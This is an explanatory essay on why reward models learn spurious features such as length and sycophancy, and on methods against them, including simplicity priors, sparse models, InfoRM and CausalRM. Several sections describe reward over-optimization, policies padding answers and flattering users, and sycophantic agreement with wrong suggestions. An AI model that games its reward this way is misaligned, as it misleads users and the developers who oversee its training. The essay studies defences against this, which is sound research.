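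A reward model keeps giving weight to spurious features when they help predict choices even after the model has accounted for the genuine features it measures. Length, for example, may stand in for an unmeasured quality, or it may influence the judges. Spurious weight can also persist if the model has the wrong form, for instance if it always rewards greater accuracy but judges care about accuracy only up to a point.

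In one experiment, Moya and colleagues used a simple stand-in for preference data, in which a hidden quality determined which response was better. The genuine features were very noisy measures of that quality, while a spurious feature tracked it closely. The researchers trained small neural networks on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs and tested them on data in which the spurious correlation was reversed. Accuracy levelled off at about 25 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. More pairs could not help because the spurious feature was the better guide to quality in the training data. Better measurements of quality could help, for example from people who check the facts in each response.

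Training can temporarily give length weight even when it is only a companion. The first training step changes the weights in proportion to $\mu$, so in the example with judges who ignore length, length at first gains about a third as much weight as accuracy. Later steps must then remove this weight. In a simulation with judges who responded only to genuine features, Moya and colleagues saw the spurious weights rise and then drift down, though after 15,000 steps they were still above the predicted value. They attribute the gap to score differences that had grown too large for their approximation. The gap could also have arisen because the model had not finished unlearning the spurious features.

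### What controlled edits add

Ordinary pairs may not show whether a feature influences judges or only stands in for something that does, since the accuracy account and the mixed account produced the same table of choices. A controlled edit can test this for length. A researcher pads a response without changing its content, then shows judges either the original or the padded version against the same rival. If the padded version wins more often, length influences the judges' choices, but if the win rate stays the same, length only accompanied them.

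Statistical adjustment is a weaker substitute. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares medical answers to the same question ranked by the same AI judge, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking in one dataset, and of 1.66 to 3.00 places in another made up of conversations. These differences are large, but the longer answers may also have contained more useful medical information.

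Clean edits are difficult to make, and the lengthened legal documents in the study by Yang and colleagues were not clean in this sense. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper on search engines, comes closer. In one collection of passages, the AI-written versions were generally shorter than the human ones, so a preference for AI text could have been a preference for short text. The researchers had a language model rewrite every passage at slightly greater length while keeping its meaning, so that they had AI versions both shorter and longer than the human ones. Using this method on preference pairs would require another control, because a language model's rewrite may change the style as well as the length. Rewriting the response at its original length would show how much of the effect comes from style.

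Together with ordinary pairs, edits sort the three cases:

| Case | Weight on length after unlimited ordinary pairs | Effect of padding on judges | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | None, given overlap and a correctly specified model | None | Nothing |
| Stand-in | Persists | None | How to measure the missing quality |
| Influence | Persists | Padded responses win more often | Whether the standard rewards length |

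When length stands in for a quality the reward model does not capture, learning that padding has no effect does not help the model capture that quality. Under the accuracy account, a model that uses length predicts 85 per cent of choices correctly, and one that uses only accuracy predicts 75 per cent. The developer may accept the 10-point loss because a policy can produce longer responses without the quality that used to come with length. One way to lower the weight on length is to add pairs of original and padded responses to the training data as ties.

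Somebody also has to suspect a feature before they can edit it. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds its edited pairs with a "known transformation" that changes the spurious features and roughly preserves the others. A developer can apply such a transformation to length or flattery, but not to an unforeseen feature like OpenAI's goblins.

### Bias or preference?

If padding a response raises its win rate, then length sways judges, but we still have to decide whether the reward model should reproduce that influence. One judge may skim both responses and take length as a sign of effort, while another may find a slower, more repetitive explanation easier to follow. Both choose the padded response, so we can't tell from any record of their choices which judge has a bias and which has a preference.

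Moya and colleagues conflate whether a feature should affect the model with whether it affects annotators. They call a feature spurious because "by design" it should not determine how the model behaves, which is a statement about intent, and they allow that it may influence annotators. But they also assume that changing the feature leaves preferences unchanged. This is a causal claim, and it is false whenever padding a response makes judges prefer it. In some of their simulations, the judges did respond to the features labelled spurious. The weight that training gave those features therefore accurately described the judges, and more data would only have made it more precise.

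Asking judges for more than a single choice can help clarify intent. Repeated judgements reduce noise. Having the same people judge both versions, as Yang and colleagues did, rules out differences between judges as the cause of a change in the result. But a stable bias will show up in repeated judgements as reliably as a stable preference.

Giving judges more time or information is a better test of whether the effect of length is spurious. If judges favor longer responses because they skim, the effect should shrink once they have read both responses carefully or seen a list of factual errors. Few people would defend a preference that disappeared for that reason. If the effect persists, it could be either a preference or a bias that careful reading does not remove.

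There is some weak evidence from better-informed judges. *Editing with AI* (2025) studied doctors who reviewed AI-drafted answers to patients. They edited 34 of 144 answers, typically shortening them, from an average of 356 characters to 264. This suggests that the doctors thought some of the detail was unnecessary, but the study does not compare them with patients. One doctor deleted a sentence saying that drugs used in surgery might cause drowsiness, which some patients might have wanted to know. A developer also cannot assume that the doctors endorsed the answers they didn't edit, because they said they often left an answer alone if it was "not completely wrong".

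Explanations can show what a judge was responding to. Picking the padded response because it "covers more" is a mistake that a researcher can check, but a developer might accept a judge's explanation that the slower pace helped. But people can be wrong about their own reasons, and one of the doctors thought the AI-written answers could "manipulate our thinking".

Preference data also depends on the question raters are asked. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters compared several kinds of reply to 25 online requests for advice. Human advice expanded by a language model came first when raters judged which reply was best overall, but it fell behind two kinds of reply that started from GPT-4o's advice when they judged long-term benefit. The expanded human replies averaged 317 words, but the study does not show that length caused the change in order. Because two reasonable questions can produce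 different winners from the same replies, a developer who trains on the answers to one of them has to decide which question expresses the intended standard.

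## Does a prior for simplicity favour the genuine feature?

Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this rule fails when an observer tries to infer what a person wants from how the person acts. This setting is more general than that of a developer who might hope to use the rule to learn what judges want when the labels cannot show it.

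### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two functions, a reward and a planner. The reward $R$ represents what the person wants, and assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The planner $p$ turns a reward into behaviour, so it contains all the person's good sense, mistakes and biases. The observed behaviour $\pi$ is a complete list of what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward are compatible with that behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$. The observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, so watching for longer would not help.

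When a judge labels preference data, each situation is a pair of responses and each action is a choice between them. If she always picks the longer response, she may value length and choose correctly, or she may value accuracy and mistake length for a sign of it.

In their first theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behaviour. So the judge might pick the longer response every time and still want responses about goblins. An assistant that acts on a guess about her reward could therefore do great harm. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward compatible with her choices is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

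Results like this usually disappear once the observer prefers simple explanations, but this one does not.

### Why the shortest description doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs of a planner and a reward, which fit any behaviour and explain nothing about it:

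| Planner | Reward | Interpretation of a judge who picks longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the observed behaviour, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and picks them by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for the others | She wants exactly what she chooses and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed action, 0 for the others | She dislikes everything she chooses and always errs |

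No compatible pair can be much simpler than these. Write $K$ for Kolmogorov complexity and $p_\pi$ for the planner in the first row. Anyone who has a compatible pair $(p, R)$ can compute the behaviour by running the planner on the reward, and anyone who has the behaviour can write down the first degenerate pair with a few extra instructions. So

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_1, \qquad K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2,$$

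where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Together these give $K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$ for every compatible pair, including the true one. The same argument works for the other two rows.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its negative. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats any reward as $p$ would treat its negative. Then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$, and its program is little more than two minus signs longer. For example, a judge who wants accuracy and acts to achieve it is about as simple as one who wants errors but acts to avoid them.

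Reward models avoid this problem because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the planner in advance by assuming that judges favour the higher-scoring response. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what people want or how rational they are that we cannot learn from observation alone. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and infer that people must share such assumptions.

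They give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has a better hand. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, but either could explain her call. Examining how she reached her decision could show which reward she has, but only to someone who already knew what each step in her thinking meant.

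Fixing the planner as Bradley–Terry does still leaves the question of length open. In the numerical example, the fitted weights were 1.10 on accuracy and 1.73 on length. Suppose the judge endorses a part $g$ of the weight on length, and the remaining part $b$ is a bias:

$$P(\text{A chosen} \mid a, \ell) = \sigma\big(1.10\,a + (g + b)\,\ell\big), \qquad g + b = 1.73$$

The labels determine only the sum $g + b$. A prior for simple planners would set $b$ to zero and count all the weight on length as genuine, as in the second row of the table. A prior for simple rewards would set $g$ to zero, but by the same reasoning it would also count accuracy as a bias and leave a reward of zero, as in the first row.

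### Objections to the argument

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, so one could design a language in which the true planner and reward have the shortest possible program. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, and restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as running a planner or negating a reward take little code. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But a designer would already need to know a good deal about the true pair to choose a language that favours it.

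A critic could penalize slow programs as well as long ones. The second degenerate pair looks slow, because its planner has to simulate the whole behaviour once for every available action. But the first is about as fast as the behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the others can be nearly as fast if the planner is allowed to read the reward's code. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes all three degenerate pairs, but one can get around it by dividing the situations into two groups and using a different degenerate pair in each.

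The weakest part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a reasonable account of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong that effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. They also consider whether a short principle could generate all these details, such as that people do as well as they can with limited computation. They answer that this idea seems extremely difficult to apply, and that using it to recover human goals from evolution would assume that humans and evolution have roughly the same goals.

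Even if the conjecture is false, Occam's razor would only rank the reasonable account equal to the degenerate ones, and it would not rule out the reversed reward.

A more practical response is to learn how people err separately from what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the impossibility theorems apply when a program learns both at once from a single stream of behaviour. They report that earlier work on learning the two in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties. They also cite evidence that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. Even a rough account of judges' mistakes might therefore help. For preference data, though, that account would be something like "judges skim and are impressed by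 length", which names the spurious feature.

### What comparisons can identify

The prospects look much better if the planner is known. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) assume that judges compare sequences of actions according to a Bradley–Terry rule. They work out which rewards cannot be told apart, even with unlimited comparisons. If judges compare every fragment of a sequence, including single steps, the comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen. If they compare only complete sequences, some reward can move between earlier and later steps without changing the comparisons, provided the differences between the sequences' totals stay the same.

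These results rely heavily on judges making mistakes of exactly the assumed kind. If response A is better than response B by 0.1 points, a Bradley–Terry judge picks A about 52 per cent of the time. If the gap is three points, she picks A 95 per cent of the time, so the size of the gap can be inferred from how often she errs. A judge who never erred would pick A every time in both cases, so only the order could be inferred from her choices. Skalse and colleagues note that the size can't be inferred under many other kinds of noise either.

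The comparisons identify the score that predicts choices, including any bias in the judges. They do not determine the reward of events that cannot occur in the setting where people made the comparisons. Skalse and colleagues observe that if a developer learns a reward in one setting and uses it in another with very different possibilities, the result mostly depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to choose some functions over others that fit equally well. For a reward model, this is the inductive bias of a neural network.

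### Is the feature learned first the genuine one?

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which Shah and colleagues, among others, described in 2020 as simplicity bias. Someone who follows Occam's razor would take a pattern's simplicity as a reason to trust it, but researchers who study shortcuts, meaning easy cues that a network uses instead of the intended ones, tend to find it suspicious. Learning from failure, a method that Nam and colleagues proposed in 2020, assumes that the feature a network learns first is spurious, and trains a second network mainly on the first one's mistakes.

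If people want accuracy, a prior against simple features works better than a prior for them. A network can detect length much more easily than accuracy, so a method that favoured the easier feature would keep rewarding padding.

The opposite happens when people ask for one-line answers. Brevity is then the genuine feature and is still easy to detect, while the spurious feature might be something subtle, such as a resemblance to a particular language model's writing style. A first network would learn that short answers win. It would get pairs wrong when the longer answer won, perhaps because judges liked its style. Learning from failure would give those pairs extra weight, so the second network would rely more on style and less on brevity. Methods of this kind failed in the same way on images in Lin and colleagues' work with reversed digits.

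Preferring models with few features has a similar weakness. A standard technique adds a charge for the size of each weight:

$$\min_{w_a,\, w_\ell}\; \mathcal{L}(w_a, w_\ell) + \lambda\big(|w_a| + |w_\ell|\big)$$

In the numerical example, a penalty $\lambda$ above 0.35 removes both features. Between about 0.20 and 0.35, the best model keeps only length, which is the wrong result under the accuracy account. Below 0.20, it keeps both. No value of $\lambda$ keeps accuracy and drops length, because length is the stronger predictor.

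### A sparse reward model

Sparse models may still work if the spurious features in real data are mostly weak or scattered. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) built a reward model on this idea without naming any bias. A language model reads the prompt and response and outputs the strengths of 1,024 factors. The score is a weighted sum of these strengths, and neither the strengths nor the weights can be negative. During training, a penalty pulls both towards a prior intended to leave most of them near zero.

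Duan and colleagues trained a small base model on 40,000 preference pairs. Their method reached 72.5 per cent accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 64.5 per cent for ordinary training. They also tested the effect of length on the "Hard" part of another benchmark, in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

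But accuracy on those hard pairs rose only from 33.6 to 36.3 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. So the sparse model still scored the longer, worse response higher in most of these pairs, although its scores followed length much less closely overall. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the sparsity penalty. When the researchers made the penalty ten times weaker, performance across all their tests declined somewhat, but RewardBench accuracy stayed about the same, at 72.7 per cent.

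The factors also give little reason to think that sparsity selects genuine features. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe the most heavily weighted factors and found similar themes in several training runs, including polite refusal of unsafe requests and, in every run, step-by-step or list-style writing. People sometimes prefer a list because they want one and sometimes merely because it impresses them, and the sparsity penalty cannot distinguish these cases. The themes also overlapped. In a run with a different base model, GPT-5's descriptions linked the same factor to list-style writing, shallow answers and direct compliance with unsafe requests.

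Duan and colleagues argue that their factors are unique apart from order and scale, under two conditions that they say the model satisfies. Even if they are right, a developer who knew the factors would still not know which ones the intended standard rewards.

### Biases that a linear edit can and cannot remove

If spurious features were always simple, a developer could search for simple features and remove them. Fein and colleagues found that some are simple and others are not. Their edit subtracts a direction $d$, of length one, from a reward model's activations $h$ for a response:

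$$h' = h - \alpha\,(d^{\top} h)\,d,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes everything that lies along $d$.

The edit worked fairly well for length. In the older reward model, which favoured long responses, the correlation between length and score on a broad benchmark fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across the five reward models fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. When the researchers used the edited reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Similar edits reduced a bias against expressions of doubt and, in some of the models, a bias towards answers in particular positions.

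Sycophancy was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself and added a suggestion from the user. The five models agreed with wrong suggestions in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. The researchers found no linear edit that reduced this agreement without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. They grouped sensitivity to the style of particular language models with sycophancy, because the signal is entangled with the content of the response. The correlation between reward and a response's resemblance to a given model's style was about 0.1 on average, but 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for some models.

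So neither rule about simplicity identifies the spurious features. Most people would call both length and sycophancy spurious in these tests, but only length has a simple representation, and genuine features can have simple representations too.

### The base model settles what the labels leave open

If the labels fit several scoring functions equally well, training still has to end with one of them. A small calculation shows how the starting point can decide which. Take again the case without overlap, in which the more accurate response is always the longer one and the labels determine only the sum of the two weights. If judges choose that response 85 per cent of the time, the sum is 1.73. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays where it began:

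| Starting weights (accuracy, length) | Final weights (accuracy, length) | Chance that a short accurate response beats a long inaccurate one |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0 | 1.37, 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 0, 1 | 0.37, 1.37 | 0.27 |

All three models make the same predictions on pairs like those in the training data. They disagree only on the new kind of pair, where the labels provide no guidance.

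*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in real reward models, which start from a language model with billions of weights. The study examined ten public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. Each reward model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a response to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The study then compared the scores for two groups of words that psychologists use: agency words such as "success", which concern individual goals, and communion words such as "friends", which concern relationships.

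Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. On average, the 10 top-scoring answers included 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words, before any preference training.

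Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with the same preference pairs and training settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs on another dataset, more pairs reduced the gap, and about 100,000 seemed to be needed to offset most of it. Models built on Qwen, Alibaba's language model, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. A publicly available pair of reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000, possibly because their developers used a training method that deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

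These experiments tested one-word answers and mainly one contrast in values, so they don't show how much the base model affects ordinary conversations. Calling a preference for "freedom" over "love" spurious would also require knowing how the intended standard ranks the two. The preference pairs probably contained little information about that choice, so the preference came from the base model.

The same can happen with a feature such as confidence. Fein and colleagues tested two eight-billion-parameter reward models that came from the same developer and shared a training process but had different base models. They measured whether each model preferred high stated confidence when the answer was right and low stated confidence when it was wrong. The correlation was 0.350 for the model built on Llama and 0.182 for the one built on Qwen.

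The base model also affects which features count as simple. If it already represents flattery along a single direction, the reward model can learn to reward flattery from few examples, while one built on another base model may need many more. A developer who relies on a network's preference for simple functions is therefore relying on what the base model learned from its own training data. This is a practical version of the objection that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language.

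### Preferences with exceptions

A prior for simplicity is especially likely to discard preferences that depend on context. Many people want a long answer when they ask for one and a short answer otherwise. The rules "longer is better" and "shorter is better" are both simpler than this preference, but neither describes it correctly.

A simplicity prior favours keeping the exception only if it comes up often enough in the data. One version of Occam's razor selects the rule that minimises the total number of bits needed to state the rule and then record the labels given that rule. Suppose judges choose the longer response 90 per cent of the time, except on the 1 per cent of prompts that ask for a one-line answer, where they choose the shorter response 90 per cent of the time. Including the exception in the rule saves about 0.025 bits per pair when recording the labels. If the exception takes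 100 bits to state, including it reduces the total after about 4,000 pairs. If only one prompt in a thousand asks for a one-line answer, it takes about 40,000 pairs.

With enough data, this form of Occam's razor recovers the exception, but a fixed penalty on weights may never do so. If the model has a separate feature for length on prompts that ask for one line, that feature is zero in 99 per cent of pairs, and any $\lambda$ above 0.01 removes it however many pairs the developer collects. Sparse models can avoid this problem if they combine the prompt and the response before applying the penalty, as Duan and colleagues' model does. One of its factors could in principle represent whether a response is as long as the user asked for.

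A linear edit lacks this flexibility because it removes the same direction in every context. This may be why sycophancy was hard to remove with one. People want a chatbot to agree with them when they are right, so agreement is genuine in some conversations and spurious in others. Confidence is similar. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for stated confidence at full strength, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.182 to 0.386 in the model built on Qwen. In the model built on Llama, whose confidence had matched correctness better before the edit, the correlation fell from 0.350 to 0.129.

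## Does keeping the least information remove the spurious feature?

Much of the information in a response does not help predict whether a judge will choose it. A designer could therefore penalize a reward model for each piece of information it keeps about a response, so that it keeps only the information that does. This penalty is a generic prior, like a preference for simple models.

### Measuring features in bits

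Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities $S$ and $Y$ it is

$$I(S;Y) = \sum_{s,y} p(s,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s,y)}{p(s)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Mutual information is zero if the two quantities are unrelated.

In the numerical example, a judge is equally likely to choose either response, so the label contains one bit of uncertainty. A feature that agrees with the label with probability $q$ carries

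$$I = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits about it. Accuracy agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time and carries about 0.19 bits, while length agrees 85 per cent of the time and carries about 0.39. Together they carry 0.49 bits, which is less than the sum because they often favour the same response.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 2000. A program converts its input $X$ into an internal representation $S$, and predicts the label $Y$ from $S$ alone. Training looks for the representation that achieves

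$$\max_{S}\; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S)$$

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalizes all information about the input, with a positive weight $\beta$.

Suppose that a representation of a preference pair must keep each feature whole or drop it:

| Features kept | Bits about the label | Bits about the pair | Objective at β = 0.05 | Objective at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
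| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.19 | 1 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Length | 0.39 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.49 | 1.91 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

When the penalty on information is below about 0.11, the best representation keeps both accuracy and length. Between 0.11 and 0.39 it keeps only length, and above 0.39 it keeps neither. As with the penalty on the size of weights, there is no setting at which it keeps accuracy and drops length. Under the accuracy account, a bottleneck with room for one feature discards accuracy, the genuine feature, and keeps length.

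A real representation can also keep a noisy mixture of the two, but this does not help accuracy. In the exact solution, the mixture depends on a pair only through the probability that a well-trained ordinary model would give each choice. That model gives a more accurate but shorter response a 34.6 per cent chance of winning, so the mixture never favours that response.

The bottleneck removes length when length predicts the preferred response only through its correlation with accuracy. In the earlier case of judges who ignore length, the longer response wins 58.75 per cent of the time. Length alone then provides about 0.02 bits of information about which response wins, and it adds nothing once accuracy is known. With any penalty on information below 0.19, the bottleneck keeps accuracy and drops length. Ordinary training would also give length zero weight if it had unlimited pairs, so the benefit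 of the bottleneck is that it needs fewer. If the more accurate response is always the longer one, however, both features carry the same information, and the objective does not favour either one.

### How InfoRM works

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, applied the bottleneck to reward models. Their model scores a response in three steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and response. In place of a score, its last layer outputs 128 means $m_k$ and 128 standard deviations $u_k$. This part is the encoder.
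2. The program draws a random number $\epsilon_k$ from a standard normal distribution for each of the 128 dimensions and computes $s_k = m_k + u_k\epsilon_k$.
3. A small network, the decoder, converts these 128 numbers into a score.

Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) - \beta\big(C(x,y_w)+C(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad C = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k\big(m_k^2+u_k^2-1-\ln u_k^2\big)$$

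The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. The penalty $C$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's output and a standard normal distribution. A dimension with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 adds nothing to the penalty, because it is pure noise and reveals nothing about the response. To convey information about the response, the encoder must move the mean or reduce the standard deviation, and either change raises the penalty. For example, a dimension with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds about 0.82.

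This charge stands in for mutual information, which nobody can compute exactly for long texts. Miao and colleagues start from a slightly different objective, $I(S;Y) - \beta I(X;S \mid Y)$, which charges only for information about the response beyond what it shares with the label. Since the program computes $S$ from the response alone,

$$I(X;S \mid Y) = I(X;S) - I(S;Y) \le I(X;S),$$

so charging for $I(X;S)$ can only lower the objective. They then replace $I(S;Y)$ with the average log-probability that the model gives to the recorded choices, and $I(X;S)$ with the average of $C$, which is never smaller than $I(X;S)$. Apart from a constant, the result is a lower bound on the original objective. It is called a variational bound, and training raises it by adjusting the encoder and decoder. One consequence of these replacements is that the finished method charges for all information about a response,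 including what predicts the label.

Miao and colleagues describe spurious features as ones that correlate with the labels but are irrelevant to actual human preferences. However, $Y$ in the objective is the recorded label, and a feature that fits their description helps to predict it. The objective therefore creates an incentive to keep the features it is meant to remove.

Someone also has to choose how heavily to penalize information. Miao and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and settled on 0.1 because GPT-4 most often preferred the resulting language model's answers. These weights are not on the same scale as those in the table above, since InfoRM penalizes information for each response separately. But in the example the weight determines whether the reward model stays accurate, and choosing it for InfoRM relied on GPT-4's judgements as well as the preference pairs.

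### InfoRM's results

In a simulation, Miao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized a language model against each of them. With ordinary reward models, the large model's score for the language model's outputs eventually fell while the small model's kept rising, which is over-optimization. Flipping 25 per cent of the labels at random made this worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without the flipped labels. However, the large model was both the judge and the standard of quality, so its biases counted as part of quality, and the simulation did not test whether InfoRM can remove a bias in the judge's choices.

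They then trained reward models with about seven billion weights on human preferences, and had GPT-4 compare the language models that resulted. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost, with ties making up the rest:

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
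| Ordinary, with a penalty for moving from the reference model | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Ensemble of reward models | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
| Reward models with averaged weights (WARM) | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

Language models trained with InfoRM also wrote much shorter answers across about a dozen sets of prompts. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out length, and argue that people care about detail but not about length itself. We can't tell from average length whether the missing words were padding or detail. GPT-4 preferred the answers, which suggests that they lost little of value, at least by GPT-4's standard.

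*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to four language models. InfoRM again beat the ordinary reward model on every set of prompts. It did less well against an ordinary reward model combined with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM won 29.7 per cent of these comparisons and lost 37.8 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B, and won 25.1 per cent and lost 27.3 per cent with Llama3-8B. Miao and colleagues report that some over-optimization remained on such prompts and add a second penalty during policy optimization to reduce it.

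On test pairs from the same source as the training data, the accuracy of InfoRM and the ordinary reward model usually differed by less than half a point. On RewardBench, InfoRM scored 1.2 to 3.8 points higher, depending on the base model. This suggests that the information the bottleneck discarded was of little use for predicting choices in the original data and probably reduced accuracy on other data.

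### The case for compression

Those results fit the most favourable view of the method, that many spurious features are weak and specific to the training set. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs and 1,000 features that have nothing to do with the choice. By luck, each feature will typically agree with the label about 50.5 or 49.5 per cent of the time, so it will appear to carry about 0.00007 bits of information about the label. Together they appear to carry about 0.07 bits, more than a third of what accuracy carries. An ordinary reward model will give all of them some weight. If keeping each feature takes a full bit, even a very small penalty per bit removes them and leaves accuracy and length in place. This is an advantage over methods that need a name for each feature, because a developer could never list a thousand accidental features by hand.

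The randomly flipped labels in the simulation are this kind of noise. No general feature of the responses predicts which labels are flipped, so a model can fit a flipped label only by memorizing details of that particular pair.

Even here, removal is not guaranteed, because an encoder could combine all thousand features into one number that takes little information to keep. In the extreme case, a network that had memorized every training label could pass each label through the bottleneck as a single bit. InfoRM trains on each pair only once, which leaves less opportunity to memorize.

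Miao and colleagues also cite a theorem that puts an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. The limit is lower when the representation keeps less information about the input. But the theorem assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not rule out errors from a correlation that holds throughout that distribution and fails once a policy starts to exploit it.

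### A causal part and a non-causal part

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents CausalRM, which builds on InfoRM. CausalRM's encoder produces a "causal" vector with 128 dimensions and a "non-causal" vector with 512. The score depends only on the causal vector, and length and flattery are meant to end up in the non-causal vector without anyone naming them.

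Four elements of the training objective determine what goes where:

- The causal part must predict the recorded choices.
- Both parts pay a charge for information, as in InfoRM.
- The two parts together must allow a decoder to reconstruct the language model's original internal summary of the response, so the encoder cannot simply discard everything that is hard to use.
- A second predictor, the adversary, learns to predict the choices from the non-causal part. Training adjusts the encoder to make the adversary fail.

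The preference labels alone therefore distinguish the two parts. Information that predicts the labels belongs in the causal part, and the rest may go in the other.

In the numerical example, this puts length in the causal part, which is wrong under the accuracy account. If the encoder stored length in the non-causal part, the adversary could use it to predict 85 per cent of choices, so training would push length out. Moving length to the causal part keeps it from the adversary and also improves the predicted score. Accuracy goes to the causal part too, because it predicts 75 per cent of choices. Only features unrelated to the labels remain in the non-causal part.

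This adds only one rule to the preference pairs, that predictive features count as genuine, so it doesn't specify what is spurious. The pairs are the same whether the accuracy account or the length account is true, so the division into parts is the same too.

The paper's proof of identifiability assumes several environments and a learned representation whose distribution is the same in all of them. But the training procedure receives no environment labels, and no term in its objective compares environments. The theorem therefore relies on information that CausalRM does not have. The paper acknowledges that recovering true causes from preference data alone remains an open problem in general.

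CausalRM nevertheless performed better than InfoRM in the paper's tests. On mathematics problems like those in its training data, it picked the better solution in 70.1 per cent of pairs, against 67.9 for an ordinary reward model and 66.1 for InfoRM. Its scores also varied less with length than those of two methods that explicitly control for it. When the researchers grouped correct solutions by length and averaged the scores in each group, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.03 for CausalRM, against 0.09 and 0.12 for the other two. The mathematics test suits the approach because each pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution, so the labels don't depend on judges who might favour longer answers.

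### A planted phrase that predicts the label

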